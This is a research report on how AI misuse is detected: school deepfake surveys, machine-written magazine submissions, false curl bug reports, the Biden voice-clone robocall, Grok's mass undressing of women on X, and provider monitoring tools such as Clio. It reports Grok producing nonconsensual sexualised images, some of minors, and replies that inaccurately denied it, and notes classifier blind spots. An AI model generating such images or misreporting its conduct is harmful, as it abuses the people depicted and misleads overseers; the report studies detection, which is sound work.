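CDT (2024) also reports, as a measure of general awareness of deepfakes, that 40% of pupils surveyed had heard of a deepfake of some kind involving their school. This figure is easy to misuse because it includes harmless jokes (18%) and fakes that were offensive but not sexual (18%). Only the 15% figure concerns sexual deepfakes.

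The 15% is also the share of pupils who had heard of a case, not the share who were targeted. At Radnor High School, which has slightly more than 1,000 pupils, the videos had five known targets, but nearly every pupil could have heard about them. Laird and colleagues extrapolate that 2.3 million American high school pupils had heard of a sexual deepfake, but there could have been far fewer incidents.

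RAND's figure has a similar limitation, since it would include non-sexual deepfakes, such as a video faked to show a pupil making racist remarks. Principals of middle schools (20%) and high schools (22%) reported deepfake bullying more often than principals overall, but principals can report only the cases they know about. The English figure of 23% and the figure of 11% for American teachers two years earlier cannot show a trend, because the two polls differ in country and wording.

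Thorn and UNICEF asked children directly whether they had been targets, which comes closer to measuring the harm. Thorn's 6% represents about 46 teenagers, and caregivers had to consent before a minor could take part. UNICEF weighted each country's rate by its population and internet use, and estimated that at least 1.2 million children were targets in one year. A national rate of 1 in 25 rests on roughly 40 children's answers. Both estimates are therefore uncertain, but error is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and the map.

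UNICEF's total is nearly 2,000 times the number of pupils on the map, although it covers only 11 countries and a single year. Part of the difference arises because UNICEF counted images made by anyone, including strangers and adult offenders, while the map covers only cases connected with schools. Some children may also have described a crude edit or an unconfirmed rumour. The rest of the gap consists of cases that never reached a reporter.

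### Why pupils stay silent

Some targets never find out, and nobody complains, because the person who made the image keeps it private. In Thorn's survey, about 27% of the people who had made deepfake nudes (only six or seven people) said they had kept them to themselves. When images circulate, boys may hear of them before girls do. In the CDT survey, 18% of boys and 13% of girls had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, although pupils said that girls were depicted more often.

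Friends of the boy who made the images may stay silent out of loyalty. Severe penalties may make them more reluctant to speak up, since doing so could get him expelled or charged. At Radnor, one girl texted her mother that boys who had seen the videos were now denying it. In Council Rock, though, boys went to the principal three days before one of the targeted girls told her mother.

Targets often keep quiet too. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* reports that 62% of young people who had not been targets said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of those who had been targets did. Banerji lists shame, self-blame and fear of not being believed among the reasons for not seeking help.

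The girls' fear of not being believed was realistic. In Thibodaux the principal doubted the girls, and the school punished one of them before anyone had charged a boy. A girl at Radnor called her mother in tears after an assistant principal interviewed her alone. "Mom, they think I'm lying," she said, according to O'Halloran. Other pupils at these schools could see how the girls who complained were treated.

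Targets who don't tell their parents may still act. In Thorn's survey, only 16% of targets sought no help at all. Of the rest, 60% reported the image online or blocked the person who had made it. Online reports go to the platform where the image appeared, such as Snapchat, so the school and the company that runs the nudify app may never hear of them.

### What schools do with reports

Even when a pupil tells the school, the case may go no further. Snapchat deletes the evidence, staff cannot search a pupil's phone at will, and if a boy denies the accusation, they can be left with one child's word against another's. In 2023 the law on fake images was also unclear. These problems reasonably explain some of the delays, but the schools in Issaquah and Lancaster did not ask the police for help even though they had enough information to do so.

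Schools also have reasons to keep a case from the public. Officials in Council Rock, Radnor and Thibodaux all cited limits on what they could say about pupils. Parents in Council Rock say the district never told the community about the images, even after the police had charged two boys, and that many people thought it was a rumour. The story reached the *Inquirer* 11 months after the boys' first report. If the parents had not spoken to a reporter, the case might never have appeared in any public count. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg, quoted in To Vima, describes such cases as "underreported, under-investigated and under-prosecuted".

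The CDT survey covered how schools punished the pupils they had caught, but not how long it took to catch them. Of the teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 71% said the school had suspended a pupil for a long period, expelled one or referred one to the police, and only 3% said that nobody had been punished. One in ten pupils who had heard of a case said the school never caught the person who shared it.

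Pupils reported much less help for targets. Only 15% said their school had explained whom to tell about a sexual deepfake, and 10% said it had offered help removing images. Only 13% of teachers said their training had covered whom to inform, so a girl who wants to complain may not know which adult can help.

Many schools seem to act only after their first case. Among teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 54% had received a policy on the subject, compared with 25% of other teachers. Laird and colleagues conclude that schools write policies in response to incidents. Teachers at schools with a policy may also be more likely to hear of a case. Radnor and Issaquah fit the first explanation better, since both districts faced calls for new rules only after the images had spread.

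Some schools have since prepared to handle reports of deepfakes. A 2025 Illinois law requires schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies. One high school there has an associate principal who handles such reports, according to Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* Kristin Woelfel, who co-wrote the CDT study, told Banerji that an adult's first reaction to a report can affect how well a pupil recovers. That reaction probably also affects whether other pupils report deepfakes.

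In November 2026, Banerji reported on a new survey by *Education Week*'s research centre, which found that many educators still knew little about the risk (*Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, 2026).

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that warning every pupil about nudify apps might lead some children to seek them out, and that the problem had not reached epidemic levels in schools. But she thought the publicity over the use of Grok to undress women and children in images may have decided the question in favour of teaching pupils about the apps, since schools could hardly keep them secret any longer.

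## When do the people who receive AI-made material notice first?

Teachers usually learned of sexual deepfakes from a pupil or a parent, but people whose work is to read, judge or answer what strangers send them receive AI-made material directly. Magazine editors know how many stories arrive in a normal month, and software maintainers know what a real bug report looks like. Since 2023, people in such jobs have recognised several harmful uses before any developer is known to have done so.

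### Machine-written stories at Clarkesworld

*Clarkesworld* is an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and considers work by unknown writers. It typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Quartz. Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023), a blog post archived by the AI Incident Database, that since early in the pandemic he had occasionally caught people submitting plagiarised stories for the money. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, machine-written stories began arriving too. By mid-February 2023, 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans.

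On 20 February 2023, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke closed the magazine to new work. By then he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to a news report reposted on RallyPoint. He expected the month's total to reach twice the usual number.

OpenAI could not have recognised this from a single request. Many people ask a chatbot for a short story for harmless reasons, and the company does not see where they send it. Clarke saw hundreds of stories arrive at one magazine and noticed patterns in them. He kept the patterns secret so that the senders could not avoid them. Some, such as regional trends, could also have cast suspicion on honest writers.

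Other editors told Clarke they had the same problem. It was worst at magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, which he attributed to websites and channels promoting "write for money" schemes. A developer could have found those channels, but none is known to have acted on his warning. His post was online by 17 February, less than 12 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

The magazine reopened in March 2023 with a new automated check Clarke had written. It moves suspicious stories into a separate queue only he reads. He bans a sender only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks in future. This has got the magazine through much worse surges than the one in February 2023, but it takes a lot of his time.

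Clarke also had trouble getting Google to correct its AI search summaries, which falsely stated in spring 2025 that *Clarkesworld* had published AI-generated stories. Many people complained, including some Google employees, but Clarke (2026) wrote that the claim was still appearing more than a month later. This was a fault in the tool, not misuse, but it suggests that even a well-known editor's complaints can have no effect.

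### False security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real ones. Daniel Stenberg, its founder, complained that month in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", meaning that a chatbot had made up the flaw. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

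Each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person team for half an hour to three hours apiece. The team had received eight reports in the previous week, which implies 12 to 96 hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Asking a chatbot to look for flaws in curl is legitimate, and the chatbot's developer would not know whether the user checked the answer before sending it to curl's maintainers. The maintainers received answers from many users and could test them against the code. Stenberg published a list of 21 false reports, six of which mention a buffer overflow in their titles. A buffer overflow is a common programming error in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it.

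Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping. They used the tool deliberately but often did not intend the harm, so this is a borderline case of misuse.

LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He also asked HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, for better tools. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

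The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the maintainers had more work than before.

| Reports to curl | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About two a week | More than one a day |
| Recognised as AI slop | About 20% | Almost none |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |

At these rates, the project went from confirming a vulnerability roughly every ten weeks to confirming about one a week. Stenberg said in April 2026 that the slop had given way to a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted by Willison). By 12 June, the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release (Stenberg, 2026).

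Ending the bounty probably put off some people who had been sending in chatbot answers for money. AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws, and maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same rise in good reports. Better tools therefore explain at least part of the change.

AI companies got involved with curl, but not in response to the complaints about slop. In August 2025 a Google team reported a real flaw it had found with AI. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and sent the maintainers 22 more issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of these as a vulnerability by the time Stenberg wrote.

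### Membership applications from a spammer

In July 2025 Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer, described a similar problem on a social media server he helps run. It is part of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and serves about 600 queer people interested in leather. New members have to write a sentence or two about themselves, a requirement that had kept out all but a handful of spammers in almost six years.

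That month an applicant called "mrfr" sent a well-written paragraph that mentioned the community's interests and its concern for consent. Kingsbury thought the style slightly artificial, but some real members write like that, so he approved the account. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries.

A chatbot's developer would have seen, at most, a request for help joining a club. Even Kingsbury could not identify the spam from the application alone. The pattern became clear when operators of several servers shared what they had seen. Other accounts named mrfr had introduced themselves as a car enthusiast and as a lover of experimental art, and the accounts linked to the same company, Market Research Future. Kingsbury suspected that the company or a contractor was responsible. He called the company but had not heard back when he published.

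No AI company is known to have responded, and it is unclear which model wrote the applications. Other server operators have since complained that AI-written applications are overwhelming them. It is too early to judge Kingsbury's forecast that forums like his would become impossible to run, perhaps within five or ten years.

### Mushroom guides on Amazon

In August 2023 the New York Mycological Society, a club for people who study and gather mushrooms, warned on social media about AI-written foraging guides. A beginner who trusts a bad description could eat a deadly species. Samantha Cole, who had reported on the Reddit deepfakes in 2017, investigated the guides in 404 Media's *‘Life or Death’*.

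The authors' records were more revealing than any single book. A "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe" had published 37 books on food and health within several months. Her biography mentioned a doctorate, but the university had no record of her. Another supposed author had published 19 titles in two months. The nature writer Rebecca Lexa noticed that a third, with 26 books, had no online presence apart from an Amazon page.

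Amazon was better placed than the foragers or the chatbot's developer to notice such output, because it could see every book an account published and when. It deleted three of the suspect titles after 404 Media sent it links. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon also told the *Guardian* it was looking into the matter.

The evidence that a chatbot wrote these books is inconclusive. 404 Media relied partly on ZeroGPT, a program that estimates how much of a text is machine-written, and such programs make mistakes. Its article also did not identify anyone whom the guides had poisoned. The society's members had met people gathering a deadly species in a park near New York, but that was before the AI books appeared. The foragers noticed a danger, possibly before it injured anyone.

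### President Biden's cloned voice

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote" for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. *'What a bunch of malarkey'* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reports that the state's attorney general was investigating reports of the call by Monday.

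The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that three voters who later sued over the calls all realised the speaker was not Biden, and all three voted. Their experiences do not show how many people the call fooled, because someone who believed it and stayed at home may never have found out that it was fake.

Reporters and outside experts then worked out which tool had made the recording. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how Bloomberg ran the recording through a detector from ElevenLabs, the company whose voice cloning 4chan users had abused a year earlier. The detector gave only a 2% likelihood that the recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The security company Pindrop removed the background noise and silences, cut the audio into 155 quarter-second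 pieces and compared it with samples from more than 100 voice generators. It concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced the voice. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned copy through the ElevenLabs detector, the likelihood rose to 84%.

ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week and suspended the account responsible, according to a person familiar with the matter. It took at most six days to respond. This is the only one of these cases in which an AI company is known to have acted against the person misusing its tool, and ElevenLabs did so after outsiders had identified the tool.

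The original request probably gave ElevenLabs more evidence of misuse than a request for a story would have given OpenAI, because it combined the president's voice with a message discouraging people from voting. But ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, and it had five people moderating a service that had generated more than 100 years of audio in 12 months. It also could not see the false caller ID or the number of calls.

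Telephone companies could trace the calls. On 6 February the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office named a Texas company, Life Corporation, as their source (*Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*, 2024). The telephone provider that had carried many of the calls had already cut off Life Corporation's service. Investigators later identified Steve Kramer, a political consultant, as the person behind the campaign, and the American communications regulator proposed a $6 million fine that May (FCC, 2024).

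In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In November a federal court ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500 in total. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he said he would not pay the voters or the fine.

### Can recipients still tell?

Clarke's figures for 2025 suggest that machine-written stories are getting harder to recognise. *Clarkesworld* received 14,805 submissions that year, not counting those that led to bans, or about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number of stories Clarke found suspicious but could not be sure about rose by the same amount. Early machine-written stories were entirely generated and came mostly from outside the United States. More are now only partly generated, and the United States is the largest source.

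None of the suspicious stories had a chance of reaching the second round of reading, so the magazine could still reject what it did not want. But Clarke cannot count the stories he never suspected. He has also found human work in the suspicious queue, and the magazine has published some of it. His figures therefore show growing uncertainty, but not how often he is right.

In 2025 the curl maintainers suspected that chatbots had written some of the reports they received, but could not prove it. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that the wording and length of a report generally made AI's involvement easy to see. By then this was of little use, because every recent report had involved AI and most were accurate. The maintainers still have to check each claim. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the team agreed with one.

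In several of the other cases, the misusers were noticed because they were careless. The Mastodon spammer used one name everywhere, and the mushroom authors published dozens of books under a single identity. Both mistakes were easy to avoid. A spammer who used different names and posted normally for a few months would be much harder to catch, and moderators who became stricter in response would also turn away more real people.

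People can notice a change in volume even when no single item looks wrong. Clarke could see that an extra 130 suspicious stories were arriving each month without proving that any one of them was machine-written. But he had years of monthly counts for comparison, and a voter who gets one call or a novice forager who buys one book has no such record. The estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls in New Hampshire came from Nomorobo, a company that monitors robocalls.

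## What happened between the first warnings about Grok and the mass abuse?

In the spring of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok, a chatbot that anyone on X could address in public, to remove the women's clothes. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and also owns X. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same thread, so women found them under their own posts and could notice the misuse at once. Yet X did not restrict the feature until January 2026, after users had generated millions of sexualised images with it.

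### Kenya, May 2025

It is uncertain when the practice began. Nana Nwachukwu, who researches AI governance at Trinity College Dublin, reportedly saw requests of this kind in 2023. Grok came out that November and could not yet make pictures, so requests from that year could be evidence only of what some users wanted.

The earliest dated example comes from DUBAWA, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation. A woman posted a travel photograph on 3 May 2025. The next day another user asked Grok to remove her underwear, and Grok posted an edited picture.

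Around the same time, a woman in Kenya asked X users to edit the sunglasses out of her photograph. A man instead told Grok to expose her breasts, then made further requests. Gachie (2025), in *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot*, describes how users protested after someone shared the whole exchange. One called it a violation, and another asked whether the law offered any remedy. The article, dated before 3 a.m. Kenyan time on 6 May, also quotes a local technology site that had already seen the same practice in India.

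The American site 404 Media published its own story that day, after Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted its reporter. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that Grok put women in bikinis or lingerie but refused to show them fully nude. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe) credits Koltai with discovering the practice, but also says it seems to have first become popular in Kenya. The Kenyan users who protested have a better claim to having noticed it first.

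### From the first reports to the surge

X did not immediately answer 404 Media. The closest thing to a reply was a message Grok generated after the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked it for an explanation. The message attributed the problem to "a gap in our safeguards" and included a promise to review its policies. It is poor evidence of what xAI knew or planned. In another reply, which Gachie quotes, Grok's output had included the claim that there was no direct evidence that it was undressing women.

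DUBAWA published its investigation after 24 May and by 24 June, when RoundCheck (2025) carried it. One woman told DUBAWA that she had reported a post to X, which replied by email that the post broke no rules. Her followers reported the account that had made the request, and X suspended it but restored it within minutes. In June, a post drawing attention to the practice got more than 27 million views.

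On 4 August, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Ten days later, fifteen organisations, including the AI watchdog the Midas Project, asked American authorities to investigate it. In Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), they noted that the mode did not work on real photographs that users uploaded. But they called this limit "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment" and predicted a torrent of deepfakes if xAI removed it.

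In December, xAI built its editing tools into X. The Quint, an Indian news site, later searched X for requests to undress people. The first recent successful request it found came from an account in Canada on 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December and had reached the hundreds by 30 December. According to The Independent, a new feature for altering real photographs appeared on 29 December. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply.

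| Date | Event | Days since the previous step | Days since 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2025 | Earliest dated edit | – | – |
| 6 May | Kenyan and American reports | 2 | 0 |
| By 24 June | DUBAWA's investigation | Up to 49 | Up to 49 |
| 14 August | Letter from 15 organisations | At least 51 | 100 |
| 17 December | First successful request in the new wave | 125 | 225 |
| 31 December | Surge | 14 | 239 |
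| 8 January 2026 | X limits image generation to paying users | 8 | 247 |
| 14 January | X blocks edits that undress real people | 6 | 253 |

On these dates the notice lag was two days and the response lag 247 days. Treating the December wave as a new misuse would move first use to 17 December. The notice lag would then be at most 17 days, because the international press was reporting the abuse by 3 January, and X would seem to have responded about five days after that. The 247-day response lag describes the case better, because users were already making the same request of the same chatbot in the same public threads in May.

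The figure of 247 days would be too high if xAI had quietly made Grok refuse such requests for part of 2025. The gap before 17 December in The Quint's search is consistent with this. But a person who worked on Grok's image generator told the *Washington Post* that they often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

### How many images?

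Several groups measured the surge as it happened or soon afterwards. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify them, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of these people looked like women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

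Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were to someone else's post. This fits the reports that users were altering strangers' photographs, but these figures cover every mention of Grok, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of the posts were requests for an image. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

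Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). She also estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. If both figures describe the same day, Grok posted roughly 190,000 images in total that day. This is less than half the daily average the *New York Times* found for the surge, so Oh may have captured only part of the output or chosen a quieter day.

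The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published the two largest estimates on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count Grok's images. They found 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. One AI model then picked out images of women from a set of 525,000, another judged whether these were sexual, and people checked a selection.

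| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Most of the difference comes from whom each group counted. The Independent reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women, which is close to the *Times*'s total. CCDH also covered a slightly longer period, which added only about 200,000 images of any kind. The *Times* called its estimate conservative, while CCDH counted anyone in swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

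Neither total measures how many sexual deepfakes were made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not consider the prompts, so its figure includes pictures generated entirely from text. It would also include bikini pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk apparently did.

CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children needs extra care because it is based on 101 images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. Even the lower figure would mean well over a thousand such images a day.

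### What X and xAI said and changed

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). When the BBC asked xAI for comment, it received only an automatic reply, "legacy media lies" (Dawn, *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’*, 2026). X's spokesperson said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

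Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. The requests that researchers collected don't fit this account. Users typed short, plain instructions to put a woman in a bikini, and in several of Bouchaud's examples the person in the photograph was a teenager.

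On 8 January (9 January according to Engadget and The Independent), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to The Quint, some paying users were still getting pictures of undressed people on 23 January. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

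The new limits did not at first apply to Grok's separate app and website. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues fully clothed. They sometimes told Grok that the person had not consented. Particle News' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 in a later round. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

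Later filters seem to have helped. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a mid-2026 *WIRED* investigation in which researchers said Grok appeared to be undressing fewer real people. But sexual deepfakes of famous women were still on the service.

### The investigations

Governments reacted within days of the surge. India demanded a report from X within 72 hours and found the first answer inadequate. Indian government sources said X had blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Paris prosecutors widened an existing criminal inquiry, and Australia's online safety regulator opened an investigation after reports of image-based abuse doubled since late December, according to Deepfake Watch's *The Great Undressing*. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general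 wrote to xAI (Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026)).

The main European investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that on 14 October Ofcom announced it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. By then it had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, a problem X had since corrected. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law over illegal images or its handling of complaints.

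The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January and was still working on it in early December. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. An EU ban on nudify apps took effect in the week her article appeared, but she doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

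### Why did the warnings change so little?

Perhaps the warnings never reached anyone who could change Grok. The August letter was addressed to prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, not to xAI, although press accounts later described it as a warning to the company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Washington Post*) reports that X's safety staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people.

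Despite these difficulties, the company had plenty of information, even if it did not always reach the right team. X had considered and rejected at least one woman's complaint, and 404 Media and DUBAWA had asked it for comment. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that workers at xAI saw the requests themselves.

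The evidence that managers discounted the warnings is stronger. X's email to the woman who complained is especially useful because it does not depend on former employees' memories. Whoever rejected her complaint may have read the rules narrowly. Grok was refusing full nudity in May, so staff could have thought the safeguard was working. The number of users making these requests also seemed small at first, and Newcombe mentions only dozens.

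That defence weakened over the summer. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk pushed for users to spend more time with Grok while xAI loosened its limits on sexual material. By then, one worker had been told it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people for training. Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, cites a Business Insider report in which former employees said they had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Much of this evidence comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither X nor xAI answered the *Post*'s questions. The evidence shows that people inside the company warned of the danger, but not how seriously each manager took the warnings.

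A third possibility is that the product changed so much in December that the earlier warnings no longer applied. This is only partly true of the August letter, which specifically predicted what would happen if xAI dropped its limit on using real photographs. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, which organised the letter, acknowledged in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026) that the tool had been a separate app in August and had made it harder to use real photographs. The December version offered editing to everyone on X.

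The change in the product is an even weaker excuse for ignoring the May reports, which described users digitally undressing women with Grok in public replies on X. In the January letter, Winters treats this as a new decision by xAI and does not mention the Kenyan protests. Campaigners in Washington had apparently not connected the two either.

The December changes help explain the scale of the abuse. Grok posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. Musk's bikini picture came only two days after the new editing feature, so it is hard to say how much of the increase each caused. The Quint had found that requests were already rising before both events.

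Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the delay. Grok could already refuse requests for full nudity in May, and X blocked most of these edits on its own site two weeks after the surge began.

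## What does a developer's own monitoring catch and miss?

Grok's users publicly asked it to undress women, so anyone on X could see the abuse. Most requests to hosted models are private, and only the provider can search them for misuse. Through these searches, providers find some operations that nobody outside had noticed. They miss others, and sometimes they do too little about a danger they have noticed.

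### From a flagged request to a ban

A provider's first check is usually a classifier, a program that scores text or images for signs of a prohibited use. It can check the request, the model's answer or both. If the score is high, the provider can block the answer or flag the conversation for review.

Flags alone are of limited use because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so staff would have to read about 112 flagged conversations for each dangerous one they found.

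Providers also look for patterns across accounts by grouping similar conversations and linking accounts that behave alike. Grouping conversations can expose dozens of accounts making the same odd request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, kept to Chinese business hours and worked on the same surveillance tool.

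Human investigators then read the suspicious conversations and try to establish what the users were doing and who they are, according to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about the team that does this work. The company then bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and sometimes informs governments or other companies. Its leads come from its own detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources, so even its internal investigations depend partly on outsiders.

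### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
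3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A language model gives each group a title and a description, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

In ordinary research, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and another model removes descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic drops both protections when it looks for misuse, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

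Anthropic's monitoring tool, Clio, grouped together requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

| What Tamkin and colleagues tested | Result |
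|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 invented ordinary conversations into 20 topics | 94% correct |
| Sorting 19,488 invented harmful conversations into 18 topics | 84% correct |
| Summaries of 200 real conversations, checked by people | 96% accurate |
| Real conversations placed in the wrong group | 3% on average |
| Private information in 5,000 real conversations | About 10% |
| Private information after the summary step | About 1.5% |
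| Private information in the final group descriptions | None found |

Clio did worse on harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to poor test examples, because the model that wrote them tended to avoid harmful content. The accuracy figures measure only how often Clio sorts conversations correctly, and nobody knows what share of all misuse it finds.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A language model rated how worrying each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or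 were discussing monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

This comparison treats the language model's ratings as correct. They matched human ratings fairly well in a sample of 200 conversations, but if the model and the classifiers miss the same kind of misuse, comparing them will not reveal it. A missed flag also does not mean the user succeeded, since Claude may have refused the request.

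Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. This is a serious weakness for discovering new harmful uses, because the first person's conversations don't form a group until others try the same thing. As of 2024, Clio also did not support analysis by location. If people in one country found a new way to abuse women with Claude, analysts would probably notice only if the language or subject set those conversations apart.

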